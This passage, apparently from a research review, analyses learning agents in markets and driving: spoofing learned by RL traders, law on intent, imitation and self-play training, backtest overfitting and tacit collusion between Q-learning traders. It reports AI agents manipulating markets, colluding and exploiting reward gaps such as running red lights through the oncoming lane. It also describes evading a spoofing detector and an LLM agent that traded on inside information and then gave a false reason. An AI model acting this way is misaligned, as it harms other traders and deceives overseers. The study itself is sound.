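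Data on p are easier to find. Cartea and colleagues measured how quickly orders filled on the Nasdaq exchange in April 2023. They call the book buy-heavy when more than twice as many shares are waiting at the best buying price as at the best selling price. In a buy-heavy book for Apple shares, an order at the best buying price had a 47% chance of filling within five seconds, 12% within one second and 5.2% within half a second. By the arithmetic above, a false order that stands for a full second loses money on average, while one that stands for half a second makes money before counting the expected fine of 10. For Cisco shares, the chance of filling within five seconds was only 7.1%. The price rise of 0.02 is invented. An order for 10,000 shares would also seldom fill completely, so the real risk to a spoofer is probably smaller.

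In the same data, other traders do seem to react to the book. Traders who wanted to buy Apple shares immediately bought about 33 a second when the book was buy-heavy and about 9 a second when it was sell-heavy. But most of those imbalances presumably reflected real demand, and a false order might have a weaker effect.

### Agents that find spoofing profitable

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) includes spoofing as one of its agent's predefined actions. The agent's goal is to build up its holdings of two contracts while prices are rising. Its possible holdings are represented as squares on a small grid, with one square blocked because nobody is willing to sell. An honest purchase moves the agent one square unless the way is blocked, while a spoofing purchase moves the obstacle elsewhere. The agent's reward falls by 1 for each successful trade and rises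 by 1 when it reaches the target.

The researchers calculated the best policy from complete knowledge of the grid, so the agent did no exploration. Spoofing was among the best actions in seven of the eight squares, but it was better than every honest action in only one. From that square, the agent could reach the target in two steps by spoofing instead of four. When the researchers raised the cost of a spoofing trade to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when a false order moved the obstacle only one time in ten, spoofing remained optimal in some squares.

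The agent in this model pays the extra 3.53 every time it spoofs. If a regulator caught one spoof in a hundred, the fine would have to be 353 to have the same effect. The researchers chose a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and acknowledge that other grids might not produce it. Their model is therefore better evidence about fines than about how readily an agent would start spoofing.

Byrd's agent had to discover spoofing itself. It could buy at the market price, place an order to buy slightly below it, sell everything it held, cancel or refresh its orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. None of these actions is suspicious alone, but whether they amount to spoofing can depend on their sequence. An agent has spoofed if it buys shares, places several orders just below the market price, sells the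 shares and then cancels the orders.

The simulated market contained 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who bought below their own estimate of value and sold above it, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book. In this market, the agent learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

To prevent this, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing. The training data were 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of them from a spoofing program that he had written by hand. The network gives the agent's latest 20 actions a score Θ between 0 and 1, and the reward for a profitable trade becomes

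r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of 10 therefore counts as only 1 if the network is 90% sure that the agent spoofed. Byrd also used the network to guide the agent's choice of actions. The network scores the recent history that each possible action would produce, and the agent becomes less likely to choose suspicious actions. With this guidance, the agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though less than spoofing would have earned.

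As written, the rule for choosing actions multiplies an action's estimated value by 1 − Θ, which makes a suspicious action less attractive only if that value is positive. An action worth −10 with Θ = 0.9 comes out at −1, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it. A broader worry is that the network learned from only one hand-written spoofer, and an agent that earns more when Θ is low is rewarded for finding forms of manipulation that the network misses. Byrd cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making.

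Cartea and colleagues wanted to know when any competent learning algorithm would spoof. At each step, the market maker in their model observes its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. It can place a small or a large order on either side, trade immediately at the available price, or do nothing. Unfilled orders lapse at the end of the step. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large sell order makes it sell-heavy. Spoofing in this model means placing a large order on one side and then an order on the other side at the next step.

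Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing can be part of the best policy if the chances of an order filling meet two conditions. First, sell orders must be most likely to fill in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Second, sell orders must fill more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book and less often in a sell-heavy one. Cisco shares meet both conditions. Over five seconds, sell orders filled 17.7% of the time in a buy-heavy book, against 7.1% for buy orders. In a sell-heavy book, the figures were 6.7% and 18.5%. When both conditions hold, there is a range of values of α for which every algorithm that finds the best policy will spoof. The researchers found such a range for every Nasdaq share they examined.

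Spoofing becomes rarer as the penalty α rises, because a false order that fills adds to an inventory the firm already wants to reduce. It also becomes rarer as the spread narrows. Cartea and colleagues give a formula for a value of α above which the agent certainly won't spoof, but no market maker could set α that high. For a market maker that holds one unit, this value is always more than 0.6 times the spread. In practice, they say, α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the firm won't make markets at all. Raising α could still help, because spoofing may stop at a much lower value than the one the formula gives.

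The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy, which real agents with neural networks often fail to do. A weaker agent might therefore pass a test for spoofing that a better-trained successor would fail, much as only the larger networks stopped their cars on the highway ramp.

### Why a law about intent fits these agents badly

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Some of the policies that Cartea and colleagues found do not match this definition. For Amazon shares, in the case they plotted, spoofing was optimal only when the market maker preferred its large order to fill. It could then quickly resell at a profit, thanks to the demand its own order had suggested. A large order can mislead other traders whether or not its owner hopes it will fill, though one could argue that the researchers'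 definition of spoofing is too broad and that some of this trading is lawful.

Even when a policy does place orders only to cancel them, it is unclear whose intent a court should examine, because the designers wanted a profit and the agent is not a legal person. Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, and Byrd concludes that an agent's inadvertent spoofing might not currently be a violation. The question seldom arose before because a human trader could hardly spoof by accident.

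Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that causation may also fail as a legal test, because even an algorithm's developers may be unable to explain or predict its behaviour. A law that requires proof of intent also discourages firms from investigating what their agents have learned, because a firm that looks and finds spoofing is easier to convict than one that never looks.

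In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a dissertation on European Union law, Azzutti (2024) proposes defining manipulation by the harm it does instead of by the trader's state of mind. Barr and colleagues have also advocated this. One possible definition covers any trading that puts pressure on the price without information to justify it. Under a harm-based definition, firms would know more clearly what the law forbids, and designers could program numerical limits into their agents.

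Azzutti acknowledges that regulators would then have to decide what information is adequate and how much of the harm each trader caused. The definition could also catch innocent trades. A pension fund that sells shares to raise cash for pensions pushes the price down without knowing anything new about the company. It is also unclear whose losses should count. When Byrd put his hand-written spoofer into the simulated market, the fast traders lost money, but the other traders gained a little, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them. If the law sets a numerical limit, an agent that maximises profit will have a reason to trade right up to it.

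Azzutti also proposes treating an agent's conduct as the firm's own, as the law often does with an employee's. His reasons are that an agent has no assets to pay a fine, and that a firm that had to switch off its agent could change a few components and carry on. In serious cases, the firm could be criminally liable if it was reckless, meaning it knew of the risk and went ahead without justification. Some legal scholars would rather prosecute individual traders and risk managers, because a personal conviction deters more strongly and the high standard of proof limits prosecutions to the worst cases. Azzutti replies that tracing an agent's behaviour to one person can be very hard and sometimes impossible.

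The recklessness standard is the more convincing of the two proposals because it doesn't depend on an exact measure of harm. Researchers have shown in several published studies that a plain profit objective can lead to spoofing, so a firm that trains an agent on one and never checks for manipulation would struggle to claim it didn't know the risk. The United States would have to change its approach to adopt this standard for spoofing, since the CFTC's guidance expressly excludes recklessness.

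### What trading firms use, and what regulators can see

How urgent this is depends on whether firms use such agents. In 2022 the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed and interviewed several firms that trade at high frequency with their own money. Its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), found that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures included some machine learning. Nearly all of it was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a price. The models used hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book, and hand-written rules turned their predictions into orders. The AFM found no reinforcement learning, although most of the firms thought it might become promising.

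This design avoids much of the problem described by Byrd and by Cartea and colleagues. The learning part is scored on how accurately it predicts the price, so placing a false order wouldn't raise its score. The rules that place the orders are short enough for a person to check. The firm gives up some flexibility, because the program can't discover a better way of trading than its programmers thought of.

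However, the same models are vulnerable to manipulation because they rely heavily on the balance between buy and sell orders, which a spoofer can distort. The AFM warns that a firm may take longer to notice the effect when this balance enters a model through many combinations of inputs. It also thinks that a reinforcement learning agent would probably learn to manipulate the market if other algorithms were vulnerable and it could profit from doing so. The first firms to adopt such agents may therefore find many algorithms that their agents can exploit.

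Most of the firms told the AFM that they weren't very concerned about being unable to explain their models, since anyone could judge an algorithm by its orders. The AFM disagrees, because if an algorithm seems to disrupt the market, its owner should be able to explain whether the trading was legitimate. The regulator also cautions that its sample doesn't represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings are a snapshot. The findings are now four years old, so they can't show that firms still avoid reinforcement learning.

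Azzutti's later study suggests that regulators could easily miss such manipulation. National authorities in the EU rely heavily on exchanges to report suspicious trading. They receive records of completed trades, but no continuous feed of the order book. If a spoofer cancels a false order before it trades, the order doesn't appear in those records. Supervision across several exchanges is weaker still, which would help an agent that placed its false order on one and sold on another. These gaps make c small in the earlier formula. The AFM does more than most authorities, as it monitors Dutch markets directly and is exploring machine learning to do so.

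Testing before release depends less on catching an agent in the act. EU rules already require firms to test that their algorithms don't behave in unintended ways. The pattern that Cartea and colleagues identified could serve as a first check, because a firm needs only the chances that orders will fill to use it, not access to the agent. If a market fits the pattern, the firm knows to look for spoofing in particular. A market that doesn't fit may still lead to spoofing, since the pattern is sufficient for spoofing but not necessary.

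### Objectives in words

A trading agent based on a language model can receive its objective as written instructions. A firm can tell it to make money, obey the law and treat other traders fairly, which none of the formulas above can express. But the agent may not follow all of these instructions. The insider-trading experiment described earlier, which Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023, was early evidence of this. Developers have since replaced the model it tested several times, so the result doesn't indicate how often a current agent would trade on inside information.

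Such agents can give a written reason for each trade, but that reason may be false, as the model's was in the experiment. This limits its value as evidence under a law about intent, where prosecutors often rely on a trader's messages to prove what the trader meant to do. A firm that wants to know whether its agent has used inside information should therefore compare the agent's orders with the information the agent had at the time, instead of relying on its explanation.

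## Training from demonstrations, simulation and live trial and error

An agent needs experience to learn how to achieve its objective. Developers can get that experience from recordings of skilled people, a simulator, the records of an earlier policy, or live trial and error on the road or in the market. The first three sources are safer, but each leaves something out, usually how the real world would have responded to the agent's own actions.

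### Imitation and compounding errors

In imitation learning, developers collect examples of what people did in many situations and train a network to predict the human action, so nobody has to write a reward function. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each moment as a separate prediction. But if the network steers slightly too far left, the car ends up where human drivers rarely were. The network's predictions are less reliable there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

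Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on familiar ground, and a drive lasts T steps. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 bad steps, so the average number of bad steps is at most

ε [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. At ten steps a second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, the limit is 18 bad steps for a one-minute drive and 1,800 for a ten-minute drive. An agent that recovered at once would average 0.06 and 0.6.

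Real roads are more forgiving than this, but an agent still has to learn how to recover. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the agent drives, an expert labels each situation it encounters with the right action, and the agent retrains on the enlarged data. If the expert can always recover from the agent's mistakes, the harm grows roughly in proportion to T. But the method requires letting a half-trained agent make those mistakes.

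Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, first tried adding invented mistakes to its training data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that behaviour cloning couldn't handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They altered the recorded drives so that some ended in collisions or off the road, and penalised the model for those outcomes. The resulting model drove a real car.

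Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and had agents drive simulated versions in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The reward penalized an agent only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, so the agent had to learn everything else by imitation. The table gives results for agents trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, counting any collision or departure from the road as a failure.

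| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method cut failures on the hardest segments by 38% compared with the better imitation method. It did no better across all segments, and it covered less ground, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. It failed in 2.8% of ten-second segments, or about once every six minutes, which is far too often for a real road.

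The simulator caused some of those failures. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them a replayed vehicle ran into the agent because the vehicle couldn't react when the agent departed from the recording. The same thing happened in 6 of 40 failures of the better imitation method. A recording is therefore least useful for judging an agent that has learned to drive differently from the people in it.

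### Self-play in GIGAFLOW

Self-play gets round this by letting copies of the learning agent control the traffic. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe the largest published example in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator at Apple, called GIGAFLOW, that puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and gives each a destination. One small neural network controls them all and learns from all their experience. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users travelled 1.6 billion km, about 12,000 times as far as the agent in *CaRL*. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

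An agent earns reward for reaching its destination and the waypoints before it, with smaller amounts for moving forward and keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and harsh braking. The simulator randomly sets the weights of most of these rewards and penalties for each agent, so some drive cautiously and a few will drive against traffic. Each agent observes its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to allow for all kinds of drivers. The researchers also had up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They limited red lights to ten seconds, because an agent that discounts later rewards has a reason to run longer ones.

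As the agents improve, most of their driving becomes routine and they learn little from it. The researchers discarded about 80% of the steps, keeping those where an action had turned out clearly better or worse than the network predicted. This makes unusual events count for more in training, though they still have to occur in the simulator.

The policy had never trained on human driving or on any of the test scenarios, yet it beat the best specialist agents on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged it at fault in five of these. In nearly all the others, either the benchmark's traffic drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

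In a longer test, the agent averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the comparison favors the agent because the same policy controlled every vehicle, the researchers had set all of them to put safety first, and the agents averaged only about 20 km/h.

### What agents learn from copies of themselves

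When two cars meet at a junction, a rule that the car on the left waits prevents a collision as well as a rule that the car on the right waits. Agents trained by self-play can learn either rule, but people in any one country already follow one of them.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something like this when they tried to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car that had to give way at a line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case. The agents had learned to negotiate with each other and apparently ignored the road markings. At crossings, the agents stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time.

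These agents scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. They also got past some red lights by using the oncoming lane, where the penalty didn't apply. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the one that drove better trained on 57 years of experience instead of 9,500, so the comparison isn't a fair test of GIGAFLOW. It does show that self-play doesn't reliably produce lawful driving at a scale a university can afford.

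A little human data may help agents coordinate with human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) added an incentive to resemble human driving, based on just 30 minutes of demonstrations. The resulting agents coordinated with human drivers in recordings they hadn't trained on. Recorded drivers can't be surprised or confused by the agents, so this is a weaker test than live traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to provide a similar incentive.

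### Errors in the simulator

An agent trained in a simulator adapts to the simulator's errors as readily as to its accurate parts. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until Sisask and colleagues limited the grip of the tyres. Their agents also made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls, until the researchers randomly varied steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, a technique called domain randomization. It works if the real car's behaviour falls within the range covered in training.

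GIGAFLOW's designers varied the size and responsiveness of their vehicles too, although *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a rival simulator, criticizes them for using only synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. More importantly, agents in both GIGAFLOW and the Tartu project receive the positions of nearby objects directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that engineers must address the transfer from simulation before anyone can make claims about such policies in the physical world. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to address this by training agents on simulated camera views. Its method builds on DAgger because reinforcement learning would need billions of steps.

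### What Waymo has said about its training

Waymo uses reinforcement learning as one part of a longer process. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving agent practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, with the help of a separate model called the Critic. In the outer loop, the Critic picks out poor driving from the fleet's journeys on real roads, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained agent goes through simulated tests and a safety review before release.

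In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for events its cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also change what the car did in a recorded drive, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The simulator builds on a model trained on a huge collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet never recorded, but Waymo has few real recordings to check them against.

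Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient and that simulated traffic that reacts to the car makes reinforcement learning possible. Other developers can now try this kind of training with AlpaGym, an open-source tool presented in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

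Waymo's posts are a company's account of its own product, and they omit the reward and how much of the car's skill comes from reinforcement learning. Waymo also gives too little scrutiny to its decision to develop the driving agent, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model can't recognize some hazard, the simulator may never generate it and the Critic may not notice when the car handles it badly. Waymo warns that an agent without a good critic risks "grading its own homework", and the shared model brings back some of that risk.

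### Why past prices mislead a trading agent

A trading firm can replay years of recorded prices at almost no cost, a test known as a backtest. The recorded market doesn't react to the agent's orders, just as the recorded cars in San Francisco didn't react to the agent's driving. Suppose a strategy earns 2 cents a share in a backtest, but in the real market every 1,000 shares it trades make the price half a cent worse. If it trades q thousand shares, its profit in dollars is

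backtest: 20q

real market: q(20 − 5q)

At 2,000 shares, the backtest shows a profit of $40, but the real profit is $20. At 4,000 shares, the real profit is zero. At 10,000, the backtest shows a profit of $200, but the firm loses $300. An agent trained on the replay would learn to trade as much as its limits allow. Designers can subtract an estimate of market impact from the reward, but the agent will then trade most heavily wherever the estimate is too low.

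Backtests also reward luck. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 unrelated strategies, none of which has any skill. Each one's yearly return averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10%. Over five years of prices, the standard deviation of the average yearly return is

10% / √5 = 4.5%

A worthless strategy then has a 1.3% chance of showing a return of at least 10% a year, so about 13 of the 1,000 will. The best will typically show about 14.5% a year, but it will earn nothing on average once the firm uses it. The firm would need about 117 years of prices to bring the best result from luck alone down to 3% a year.

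This problem, known as backtest overfitting, is easy to underestimate with learning agents because every training run with a different network size, reward weight or random starting point is another strategy tried, even if engineers discard it. Variants of one idea resemble each other, so 1,000 of them amount to fewer than 1,000 independent attempts, but the best result still overstates how well the agent will perform. The usual protection is to hold back some of the data and test the chosen agent on it once. If engineers see a poor result, adjust the agent and test again, the held-back data becomes part of the search. A market has only one history to test on, whereas a driving simulator can generate new traffic for every test.

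### What simulated markets add

In a simulated market, programs act as the other traders, so the agent's orders change what happens next. Designers can also simulate crashes that never occurred and run the same day many times with and without the agent. By comparing those runs, they can measure the agent's effect on the other traders, which no backtest can do.

What an agent learns in simulation depends on which traders the designers put in the market. Byrd's agent learned to spoof in a market that included ten fast traders who relied on the order book. Without them, spoofing might not have been profitable, and the same training would then have produced a policy that looked honest. Designers usually adjust the mix of traders until the simulated prices resemble real ones, for example in how often large moves occur. But different mixes can produce similar prices and still react differently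 to a large order.

Simulated markets are therefore better for finding faults than for predicting profits. If an agent manipulates prices in one plausible market, the firm has something to investigate, but an agent that behaves well there may still misbehave in another market.

### Learning and testing from stored records

A bank that has executed client orders for years has records of its actions and the market's response to them. Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy from such records alone. This is difficult for Q-learning because one of its steps selects the action with the highest estimated value. Estimates for actions that seldom appear in the records are little more than guesses, so this step tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

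Suppose the records contain 10,000 orders that the bank sold gradually and four that it sold all at once, and results vary by about 10 cents a share from one order to the next. The average result is then accurate to about 0.1 cents for gradual selling, but only to about 5 cents for selling at once. If selling at once is really 3 cents worse, there is still more than a one-in-four chance that its average in the records will be better. An agent that learned live would try selling at once, lose money and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot test the estimate. Lu and colleagues note that some methods therefore add an imitation term to keep the policy close to actions in the data. This makes the policy safer but limits how far it can improve on the old one.

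Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of records to estimate how well a new policy would perform before anyone runs it. If μ is the old policy and π the new one, a standard method multiplies the total reward of each recorded episode by

[π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

and averages the results. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s. Actions that the new policy favours count for more, and actions it would never take count for nothing.

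If the old policy sold everything at once in a random 1% of cases and the new one always does, only about 100 of 10,000 recorded orders can be used, and each counts 100 times. The estimate is no more reliable than one based on 100 orders. If the old policy never sold everything at once, none of the recorded orders can be used. Long episodes are worse because the ratios multiply across steps. A driving policy that would choose the recorded action at 99% of steps, with the disagreements scattered at random, would match every action in a one-minute drive of 600 steps only about once in 400 drives.

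Records also omit some of the reasons for an action. If human traders mostly sold at once after hearing bad news, and the news isn't in the data, selling at once will look more costly than it was. Engineers can replace missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which makes the estimates steadier but dependent on the model. None of this helps much with emergencies, because careful drivers rarely need to swerve at the last moment, so their records contain little evidence about when swerving works.

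### Exploration on the road and in the market

An agent has to try actions that nobody has recorded to find out what they do. A common rule is to take a random action at 1% of steps. At ten steps a second, a car would take about 360 random actions an hour, and any of them could be a swerve towards a cyclist. A crash in a simulator causes no injury or damage, and the next drive starts immediately. A Waymo executive points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a physical machine cannot be reset in this way.

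Learning from scratch would also take too long. GIGAFLOW's agents travelled about five times as far as all of Waymo's driverless cars had by August 2026. In one test, blocked lanes forced the agents to merge. They were still leaving their lanes and crashing after 100 million training steps, and they merged reliably only after 100 billion.

A random order in a live market usually costs a firm little more than the spread, but it can move the price, and other traders may act on it. An agent that places and cancels orders at random may also produce the pattern that regulators look for to detect spoofing.

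Supervised road testing avoids random trial and error. The car follows its existing policy, a safety driver takes over when necessary, and engineers look for situations that their simulator modelled incorrectly. They can then recreate those situations in simulation and let the agent try alternatives there. When a safety driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed, so engineers have to use the simulator to estimate that too. Waymo maintains that no amount of testing with a driver on board can reproduce everything its cars encounter when they drive alone. If so, some learning can happen only once the public is exposed to driverless cars, so it matters how a company limits its first driverless trips.

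Trading firms can begin with small live orders, which limit the loss and provide real evidence about whether orders fill, but much less about market impact. In the earlier example, an order for 100 shares worsens the price by only 0.05 cents. If prices vary by 5 cents for other reasons while the order is open, the firm needs about 90,000 orders to measure that effect to within a third of its size. With orders for 1,000 shares, it needs about 900. The firm therefore has to increase its order size in steps, and the results at each step only roughly predict the results at the next.

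Within those sizes, the firm can explore by choosing at random between options it already considers acceptable, such as selling a block now or 30 seconds later. Because it knows the probability of each choice, it can use the results for off-policy evaluation, but the estimates will cover only the options it was willing to try.

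## What trading agents learn from each other

A firm that tests its trading agent alone can miss harms such as tacit collusion. Each agent's profit depends on how the others trade, and the others keep adjusting in response. Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 Forum, that analysing each algorithm in isolation is therefore not enough. Suppose two agents have learned to place smaller orders than they would if they competed. Tested alone, either one would look like a cautious trader with steady profits, and none of its orders would look like manipulation.

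Economists first studied this problem among sellers of goods. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a price cut with cuts of their own, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Each agent could see exactly what its rivals had charged, whereas a trader usually sees only a market price that reflects everyone's orders. It was therefore unclear whether trading agents could learn to collude too.

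### A market with two learning agents

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Each asset lasts one round, like an option about to expire, and then a new one replaces it. Two learning agents know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the round, as a hedge fund with excellent research might. Noise traders buy or sell at random, for instance because they need cash. Other investors, who could be pension funds hedging a risk or amateurs following price charts, ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price falls below the long-run average. A market maker sees the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price.

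At the start of a round, an agent observes the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. It then chooses one of 15 order sizes. Its reward is its profit, and it learns by Q-learning, exploring less over time.

In the main version of the market, each unit that an agent buys raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average. If the two agents order x₁ and x₂ units, the first one earns

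x₁ × [1 − 0.002 × (x₁ + x₂)]

where the bracket is the gap that remains between the asset's value and its price. Two agents that each maximise their own profit in the current round will order 167 units. A cartel would have them order 125 each, because smaller orders leave a wider gap. The table shows the first agent's profit.

| First agent orders | Second agent orders 125 | Second agent orders 167 |
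|---|---|---|
| 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

The first agent earns more in the current round by ordering 167, whatever the second agent does. Two competing agents therefore earn 55.6 each, though both would prefer 62.5.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by the share of the cartel's extra profit that the agents capture:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

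When there was little random trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. This gain is small because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more than two competing agents.

By the formula above, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 units each. The price then moves 58% of the way from the average to the asset's true value, instead of 67%. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much the agents' orders vary compared with random ones, and orders of 146 instead of 167 reduce that measure by about 23%. In their simulations, markets with more collusion were also less liquid, meaning that they were less able to absorb random orders without leaving the market maker holding the difference.

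When the two agents colluded, the investors who ignore news lost about 108 per round, which the agents shared. Collusion raised the agents' profits by only about 10%, so these investors would have lost roughly 98 per round even if the agents had competed.

### How punishment sustains restraint

When random trading is light, the last price reveals how the agents traded. If the asset was worth 1 more than average and both agents ordered 125, the price rose by 0.50. It rose by 0.58 if one of them ordered 167, and by 0.67 if both did. Economists have known since the 1980s that firms can collude by watching such a signal. Each firm holds back until the price crosses a threshold, then competes hard for a while.

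In the table, an agent that raises its order from 125 to 167 gains 6.9 at once. If both agents then order 167 as punishment, it loses 6.9 in each round that the punishment lasts. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, two rounds of punishment cost

6.9 × (0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 13

so breaking ranks does not pay. With a discount factor below about 0.62, it would. In the simulations too, collusion at low noise weakened when the agents gave less weight to later rewards.

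Q-learning agents cannot reason about threats, so they arrive at this pattern differently. Early in training they choose orders at random, and large orders earn the most against a random opponent. Both agents therefore keep placing large orders as exploration fades, and their estimates for large orders fall towards the poor results they get when both trade aggressively. Eventually, the estimate for a small order becomes the higher one in situations where the last price move was moderate. Once both agents place small orders there, the price again moves moderately, the same situation recurs, and the good profits raise the estimate further. After a strong price move, large orders are still the best choice the agents have found, and in effect they serve as a punishment.

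Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by taking agents whose strategies had stopped changing and forcing one to trade more aggressively for a single round. That agent earned more and its rival earned less, but in the next round both traded aggressively and both lost profit. Agents with frozen policies could punish a rival in the same way.

The researchers also moved the price with an artificial order from the noise traders. An order worth 0.25% of an agent's usual order caused no reaction. Orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to about equally aggressive trading, as one would expect if agents react only above a threshold. When the researchers trained agents that could not observe the last price, Δ fell to zero.

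### How bad luck has the same effect

When random trading is heavy, agents can no longer tell from the price whether a rival has placed a larger order. At the high noise level that Dou and colleagues studied most closely, a typical random order is 100 units and moves the price by 0.20, more than twice the 0.08 that one agent's larger order would add. When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively in this market, its rival did not react. Yet both agents still earned profits above the competitive level.

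They did so because they had learned to avoid large orders after unlucky losses. If noise traders buy 100 units in the same round as an agent, the higher price costs the agent about 33 on an order of 167 and 25 on an order of 125. A run of such losses makes the agent's estimate of what large orders are worth too low. The agent then stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck the estimate is too high, but the agent keeps placing large orders and soon learns their real value. So only the pessimistic errors persist, and they affect large orders most because the results of large orders vary most.

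Agents can also easily miss the advantage of a large order, because it is smaller than the typical random error in their estimates. If the rival orders 146, raising one's own order from 146 to 167 gains only 1.7. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, an agent's estimate is roughly an average of its last 200 results, so luck alone typically shifts the estimate for an order of 167 by about 2.4. Changing the discount factor made little difference in this market, as one would expect when no agent is avoiding a future punishment.

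Collusion is weakest at moderate noise, where neither mechanism works well. The price is already too noisy for agents to link it reliably to how they traded, but the losses from random orders are still small enough for exploration to correct a pessimistic estimate. Goldstein describes this middle range as free of collusion, but the paper reports average profits above the competitive level at every noise level tested.

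Besides the amount of random trading, the number of investors who ignore news also matters. If there are few of them, the market maker sets prices mainly by estimating the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed agents must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, which makes the price a poor signal of anyone's behaviour. In such markets, Dou and colleagues found only the restraint that comes from bad luck, even when there was little random trading.

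### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, found a similar effect among market makers. In their simulation, two Q-learning agents each quote a price to a million clients, one after another, who each want to buy one share. Each client buys from the cheaper agent if its price is below what the share is worth to her, and the agents split the sale if their prices are equal. In economic theory, two competitors are enough to push the price down until neither makes a profit on average, because each gains by charging slightly less than the other.

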